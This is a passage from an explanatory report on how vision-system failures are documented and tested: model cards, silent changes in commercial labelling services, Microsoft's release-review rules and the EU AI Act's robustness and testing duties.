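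| Workaround | **None tested** |
| Repair | **Not reported** |

The entry can express the observed rate in two ways and should make clear which one it uses. At least 81% of the detector's cat reports were false. The detector also reported a cat in between about 17% and 21% of the photographs without one, depending on how many of the 38 real cats it found. The first figure is more useful to a developer deciding whether to trust a cat report, and the second to one estimating how many photographs the fault affects.

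The count of 38 may also be slightly too low. Crowd workers listed only what a caption should mention, so if the count came from their lists, it could leave out a cat asleep in the background.

The best evidence of how false cat detections affect captions comes from a cluster of photographs in which the detector commonly reported dogs, cats, men, bears and beds. Nushi and colleagues report that only 32.1% of captions in that cluster were satisfactory, compared with 57.8% overall. The cluster mixes cats with other objects, so the false detections may not explain the whole difference. In another animal cluster, mostly giraffes and zebras, 80.0% of captions were satisfactory, so a warning that the captioner "struggles with animals" would be too broad.

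When the detector lists a cat that isn't there, the error may never reach the user, because later components can leave the cat out of the caption. Someone would have to read about 200 captions to find out how often the error does reach users. They could also look for what the photographs have in common, perhaps dark furniture or cushions. If a clear condition emerged, the warning to users could be as simple as "This app sometimes mistakes cushions for cats." Until then, the developer can only tell users to doubt any cat the app mentions, and doesn't know whether that would help.

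The date field is easy to get wrong. The Pandora paper came out in September 2018, but it reused judgements that Nushi and colleagues had collected for their 2016 study. A developer who dated the test September 2018 would make it look at least a year and a half more recent than it was.

Users can also supply entries after release. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) presents Deblinder, a system that helps developers collect people's descriptions of failures and find similar cases. Unlike Pandora, such reports can reveal failures on kinds of image missing from both the training and test sets. The developer then has to test the suspected condition on new images, because reports alone don't give an error rate.

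### Services that change without notice

An entry with no version can become wrong without anyone noticing. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) sent the same photographs to image-labelling services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft about every eight days over 11 months, with a gap in the middle. They used 1,650 photographs from their research group and 5,000 from COCO. They refer to the services only as A, B and C.

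Most labels stayed the same, but service A changed its top label for 16.19% of the research group's photographs (about 270) and 5.85% of the COCO ones (about 290). The vendors did not make such changes visible to developers who used the services. Services A and C also changed how they capitalized labels. An app that searched for the exact word "dog" could have stopped finding dogs when the service began to return "Dog".

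Cummaudo and colleagues compared only the wording of the labels, so a switch from "dog" to "border collie" counts as a change even though both are correct. The study therefore shows that outputs changed, but not whether accuracy rose or fell. The same limitation affects their comparison between vendors. All three services gave the same top label for fewer than 5% of the photographs in each of the larger collections, partly because one would label the scene and another an object in it.

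They also sent service A a single white pixel. The service returned labels such as "microwave oven" and "sky", with confidence between 51% and 95%. It should have returned an error message, as it should when a camera delivers a black frame.

Cummaudo and colleagues recommend that vendors let customers keep using the version they tested and identify the model that produced each response. They advise customers to rerun a representative set of images frequently. AWS wrote in January 2019 that Rekognition was on its fourth significant version and that nobody could download it to test elsewhere. To compare versions, a customer therefore has to save the old version's outputs before the vendor retires it.

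A repeat test is fairly cheap:

1. Save a fixed set of photographs, including examples of every known failure, and record the outputs, date and version.
2. Run the set again the same day. The differences show how much the outputs vary when the system hasn't changed, which matters especially for VLMs.
3. Repeat the run every week, and whenever the vendor announces an update.
4. If more outputs change than in step 2, have people check the changed ones and update the failure entries.

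If an update changes 5.85% of labels, as in service A's COCO results, 50 random photographs have a 95% chance of including at least one change (1 − 0.9415⁵⁰). If it affects only one photograph in 1,000, detecting a change with the same confidence would take about 3,000 photographs. The fixed set should therefore include known failures as well as random photographs.

Model cards need the same updates. Mitchell and colleagues' other example compares two versions of a model that detects abusive comments. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The later version did much better, so the old card would have understated its performance.

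### Whether anyone completes and reads them

The documents in this section are a small sample, but they suggest that developers find it easier to list conditions than to test a system under them. The smile detector's card gives results for two of the eight conditions it lists, and the Rekognition card for none of its seven. The work involved is probably one reason. Shukla (2020), in *Using Model Card Toolkit for TF Model Transparency*, acknowledges that gathering information for a useful card can take a lot of time, and presents free software from Google to help. Such software can collect details that a developer already has, but it can't supply labels for photographs taken in poor light.

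Evidence about the readers of model cards is even more limited. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that cards would serve engineers, buyers, regulators and people affected by the model, but left later research to determine how each group interprets them. Cummaudo and colleagues argue that cards mainly suit machine-learning engineers, and that programmers who add a vision service to an app still lack a standard document written for them.

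Even a plain warning may not be enough. Be My Eyes warned against using its tool to read prescriptions, yet many people in Garg and colleagues' survey said they would rely on AI for medicine labels. Some of them may not have seen the warning. A developer could test whether a failure entry works by giving it to ten intended users, showing them several photographs and asking which captions they would check.

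Even a complete model card, read carefully, can mislead, because its accuracy depends on its writer's honesty. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards strictly enough to prevent this, and also recommended outside audits. Du and colleagues add that a card doesn't settle who is responsible when a system that passed its tests harms someone.

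## Making tests a condition of release: Microsoft's rules and the EU AI Act

A developer can use a model card to tell buyers how a system fails and still sell the system. Preventing the sale requires a release gate, a point that a system can't pass until someone has reviewed specified evidence. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard sets release gates for the company's own product teams, and the European Union's AI Act sets them for anyone who sells certain systems in the EU.

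### How Microsoft's teams set their pass marks

Microsoft introduced its Standard in 2019, updated it in 2022 and has recently rewritten it. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the new version has separate chapters for developing AI and for deploying other companies' AI products, and adds requirements for particular cases, such as AI agents. The steps below come from the 2022 version, *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (Microsoft, 2022), and the rewrite may have changed some of them.

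1. Early in the project, the product team writes an impact assessment, which covers the system's intended uses and its likely effects on people. Reviewers named under that part of the company's compliance process must approve it before development starts.
2. The team lists the operational factors that affect reliability, including the quality of the input. For a captioner, these might be blur, light and framing.
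3. It sets an acceptable range for each factor, and an acceptable error rate for the system within those ranges. Riskier uses may need narrower ranges or lower error rates.
4. It writes a test plan, runs the tests and records the results before release.
5. It gives customers the results and a list of unsupported uses. For services sold to other developers, this information goes into a transparency note.
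6. It updates the impact assessment at least once a year, and before each new stage of release.

The people who build a system therefore also decide how often it may fail. The Standard contains no error rates of its own. This is reasonable for rules that cover every AI product in the company, but it means reviewers have to notice when a team has set an easy target.

Teams must set a target for the largest acceptable difference between demographic groups, along with any minimum level of performance for all groups. The rules on stereotyping, demeaning and erasing people are weaker. Teams must test for these harms, try to reduce them and tell customers about the risks, but the 2022 text doesn't require a release criterion. A captioning system could therefore call women "girls" in any number of captions without failing a required criterion. Microsoft acknowledges that methods for reducing these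 harms are less advanced, but a team could still set a limit for a narrow, serious error such as calling a person an animal.

### When a system misses its target

Suppose a team sets an acceptable error rate of 5% for an app that identifies packaged products for blind users, and the app's captioner performs as GPT-4.1 did in Garg and colleagues' test, failing on 1.5% of clear photographs and 25.1% of flawed ones. The team has to try to reduce the errors on flawed photographs. If it still can't meet its criteria, it must reassess the intended uses and update the documentation. It might support only clear photographs and have the app ask users to retake the others.

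That works only if the app can recognise a flawed photograph. Suppose 60 of every 100 photographs are flawed and the app catches 48 of them. It then captions 40 clear photographs and 12 flawed ones, and its error rate is

(40 × 1.5% + 12 × 25.1%) / 52 ≈ 6.9%,

which is still too high. (The true rate could be lower, because the app would probably miss the mildest flaws.) If the team had simply written "clear photographs only" in the documentation, the captioner would have passed on paper without any change for users. Reviewers should therefore ask for a test of the whole app, including the step that rejects photographs.

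A missed criterion doesn't always stop a release. If tests show that people can't oversee a system properly, for example, the team and its reviewers must write a plan for managing the problem until they can solve it. If evidence shows that a released product is unfit for one of its intended uses, Microsoft must either withdraw that use and tell customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the product. Teams must also plan for failures that no test predicted by recording how long it would take to switch off a feature or return all users to an earlier version.

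Microsoft applies stricter oversight to what it calls Sensitive Uses, which are systems whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Teams must report them to the central Office of Responsible AI. Under the 2022 text, if a Sensitive Use needs a special evaluation and the system doesn't meet the criteria, that office decides what happens next.

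### Early studies by the Aether committee

Release criteria cover only the conditions that a team has thought of. Microsoft's Aether committee tries to find other conditions by studying new models before product teams build on them. *Frontiers of multimodal learning* reports that the committee set up groups from across the company to do this, with early access to models from Microsoft and OpenAI.

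One of these studies, carried out jointly with OpenAI, looked at models that generate images from text. People from engineering, research, security and policy tried to provoke failures and find out when they were most common, and began building ways to measure and reduce them. The committee's reports and briefings lead researchers to investigate the failures in more depth and engineers to develop measurements and safeguards for products.

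Later research measured some of these failures. The image generator DALL-E 2 was asked for photographs of a computer programmer, and annotators perceived nobody in the 500 resulting images as a woman. By the 3/n rule, the true share of images showing a woman was probably below 0.6%. An engineering team can turn such a measurement into a release criterion and run the same prompts on every new version.

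The same article reports a test of systems that take images as input, on pictures from a headset that learns to recognise objects around its wearer. CLIP was at least 10% less accurate when a picture had motion blur or an object was partly hidden. Restricting the product to pictures with neither problem would still leave many errors, because even the best model was right less than 60% of the time on them.

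Microsoft does not name any product whose release it delayed or changed because of an Aether report. The article is good evidence that engineers receive the findings, but not that the findings affect release decisions.

### What Microsoft's reviews changed

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI releases and more than 450 Sensitive Uses. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software uses the answers to select the requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks to this process, which matter because a wrong answer could send a risky product through a light review.

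Microsoft's report on MAI-Image-1, a text-to-image model, shows how tests can change a product. Testers ran the model without safety filters, then with them, and then with prompts designed to get past them. They added more detectors to deal with the remaining problems. They also found that the model could add children to pictures even when a prompt, such as "people jumping on a trampoline", didn't mention them. Microsoft made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless images.

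For MAI-Image-2, people reviewed more than 2,000 images and found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful. The report gives neither the number nor the limit that would have stopped the release. That description could fit two images or 20.

Tests can also limit who gets a product. In May 2026, Microsoft released Copilot Health, which answers questions about users' health, to selected adults in the United States, a group that matched the participants in its pre-release research.

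The report gives a total of 2,500 release reviews but not the number of products that reviewers stopped, delayed or restricted. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how strict the reviews are, because a process that approved every product could have produced the same total.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's main testing duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops and sells a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The table summarises the most relevant parts of the law as adopted in 2024.

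| Part of the Act | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Identify risks from the intended use and from foreseeable misuse; reduce them to an acceptable level; test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance |
| Article 13, instructions for use | Tell deployers how accurate and robust the system is, which conditions affect this and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people |
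| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of all three and maintain it throughout the system's life |
| Annex IV, technical documentation | Record the test data, methods, measures, limitations and results, with dated and signed test reports |

A provider has to do all this before it can sell the system in the EU. If the provider later finds that the system doesn't comply, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Unlike a model card, a test result can therefore prevent or end sales of the system.

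The Act is much less specific about how robust a system has to be. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would include a picture blurred by a shaky camera. A separate paragraph covers deliberate attacks, which would include a sticker designed to fool the system. Neither paragraph sets a minimum accuracy or lists conditions to test.

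Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The Act's wording is also awkward, because Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy in the instructions, while the requirement to declare robustness appears only in Article 13. A provider who overlooked Article 13 might report accuracy on clear pictures and leave out the results on blurred ones.

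The Act makes robustness compulsory but leaves most of the test criteria to technical standards, which European standards bodies are still developing. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has formally recognised, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Berghoff and colleagues wanted the test criteria themselves to be compulsory.

### New dates and unfinished standards

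The standards are late. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gives this delay as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The high-risk duties now start on two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.
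- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. These are products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The stand-alone systems had been due to comply by 2 August 2026, so their providers gained 16 months. They can use that time to start collecting difficult images and measuring failures, which any sensible standard will require, but they can't yet know which tests or pass marks a recognised standard will specify.

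The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system built into a product is high-risk. The system's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. User assistance, automation and quality control unrelated to safety don't count by themselves. In a laptop repair robot, software that stops the robot when someone's hand gets too close would probably be a safety component, but software that finds screws probably wouldn't, even if its mistakes damaged laptops.

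Vehicles are mostly exempt from these duties because the Act leaves them to separate EU laws on vehicle approval. A traffic-sign classifier built into a car would have to meet whatever robustness rules those laws contain.

### A captioner and a face search under both sets of rules

The next table shows which rules would apply if Microsoft developed each system and sold it in the EU. The face search, like the one in the Police National Database, is for police investigating crimes after the event. The Act doesn't apply to UK police, so the example assumes a police force in an EU country.

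| Rule | General photo captioner | Police face search |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: impact assessment, operating ranges and error rates | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft: tests for demeaning descriptions | Yes | Probably not |
| Microsoft: Sensitive Use review | Only if foreseeable use could cause serious harm | Yes |
| AI Act: Articles 9, 13 and 15, and Annex IV | Usually no | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
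| AI Act: assessment by an outside body | Usually no | Yes, unless the provider follows recognised standards |

Most captioners fall outside the high-risk category because describing photographs is neither a use listed in Annex III nor a safety function. The classification depends on the purpose the provider states. If a company sells its captioner as a general aid for blind people, the captioner stays outside the category even if many of them use it to read medicine labels.

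Microsoft's rule is broader here because foreseeable misuse can trigger a Sensitive Use review. The AI Act requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse only if their system is classified as high-risk. Microsoft's internal rules could therefore require more evidence for a captioning system than the law does.

There is a reasonable case for leaving captioners out, since most wrong captions do little harm and full technical documentation could be a heavy burden for a small company making tools for disabled people. But the people most likely to act on a wrong caption are often those who can't check it. A better compromise would be to apply the testing and instruction duties, but not the full documentation requirement, to captioners sold for reading labels or medicines.

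A captioner can move into the high-risk category if its purpose changes, for example if a company sells it as part of a medical device or to work out people's emotions from their faces. A caption that merely mentions someone is smiling doesn't count as emotion recognition. Inferring race from faces is a more serious legal risk, because the Act bans some systems that do this. The company that makes the underlying VLM may also have duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, but these don't require captions of blurred photographs to reach a particular score.

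The EU AI Act classes police face search as high-risk because it identifies people remotely by comparing their faces with a database. Suppose the provider sets a maximum false positive rate of 3%. At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec software that NPL tested would pass with a rate of 2.7% overall, even though its rate for Black women was 9.9%. The Act requires the provider to manage risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, but it sets no maximum gap between groups, whereas Microsoft's Standard would require the team to choose one.

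The AI Act would still have helped in the UK case. Police would have received information about the software's performance for each group when they got the software, instead of learning about it from a test years later. They would also have had to follow the instructions for use, so a force couldn't have lowered the threshold to get more results if the instructions set it at 0.90. The Act would offer much less protection if the instructions let each force choose its own threshold.

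The Act also requires two trained people to confirm a match separately before police act on it, unless EU or national law treats this as disproportionate. This is stricter than relying on one investigator, but it doesn't make the checks independent. If the second person knows that the first has confirmed the match, both may make the same mistake.

The public might still not see the results. The instructions go to the police, and the technical documentation is for regulators. The EU's register lists police systems in a section closed to the public. The Act alone therefore wouldn't prevent a delay like the one in the UK.

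### Voluntary guidance from NIST

A developer whose captioner falls outside the high-risk rules can still follow a recognised process. NIST, which also runs the face recognition evaluation, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation. It has four functions:

- Govern: decide who is responsible and what rules they follow.
- Map: describe the intended use, the people affected and the risks.
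- Measure: test the system and record how far the results apply beyond the test conditions.
- Manage: act on the results, including by deciding whether development or release should go ahead.

Microsoft organises its process around these functions and adds a central review before release. The framework sets no error rates, so two companies could both follow it and release captioners of very different quality. It is most useful as a checklist for a developer who has tests but hasn't decided who can stop a release based on the results.

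### Who should set and mark the test

Under Microsoft's rules, and for most high-risk systems under the AI Act, the developer chooses the images, sets the pass mark, runs the test and judges the result. The developer also wants to sell the product, so it could choose easy photographs, allow a high error rate, or narrow the intended use after a failure. This can happen without dishonesty. For example, a team that has worked on a captioner for a year may leave out badly framed photographs because it sincerely believes they are rare.

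Developers still have to do most of the testing. They can test early versions, run thousands of images after each change and fix what they find. They also have access to the system's components, which Nushi and colleagues used to simulate repairs. A laboratory that receives only the finished product can measure its failures but has fewer ways to explain them.

The UK face search case also shows that a good test isn't enough. There was no rule in that case about what had to happen when a test found a problem.

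Some checks come from people outside the product team. Microsoft's central red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025. Nearly 2,500 releases were under review over a partly overlapping year, so most products probably relied mainly on other tests. NIST's framework suggests involving internal experts who didn't build the system, or independent assessors. Internal experts are cheaper and can see confidential details, but they work for the company that wants to sell the system.

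Microsoft also hires outside firms. Over the past year, it worked with ten that test for general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The severe-risk specialists are unlikely to spend much time testing how a captioning system handles a tilted photograph of an everyday object.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) reports that several of the company's main products are certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification involves an outside audit of how a company manages its AI systems. It doesn't test each product's accuracy, so a company could be certified and still sell a captioner that fails on a quarter of flawed photographs.

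The AI Act's outside assessment is stronger because the assessor examines the technical documentation and can run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. A public regulator does this job for police systems, but most other systems listed in Annex III need only the provider's own assessment. As long as the delay in standards means that no recognised ones exist, a provider of a face-search system must use an outside assessor. Once recognised standards exist, a provider that follows them in full can choose to assess itself. Finishing the standards could therefore make the tests clearer but reduce the number of systems checked by anyone outside the company.

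Under a better arrangement, developers could test as much as they like, but someone else would approve the pass mark before the final test and supply photographs the developers had never seen. The outside tester would need at least 300 photographs per condition, or 1,800 in all, to support a claim that a captioner fails less than 1% of the time in each of six conditions. Garg and colleagues' test was about as large, so a small research team could run one of this size.
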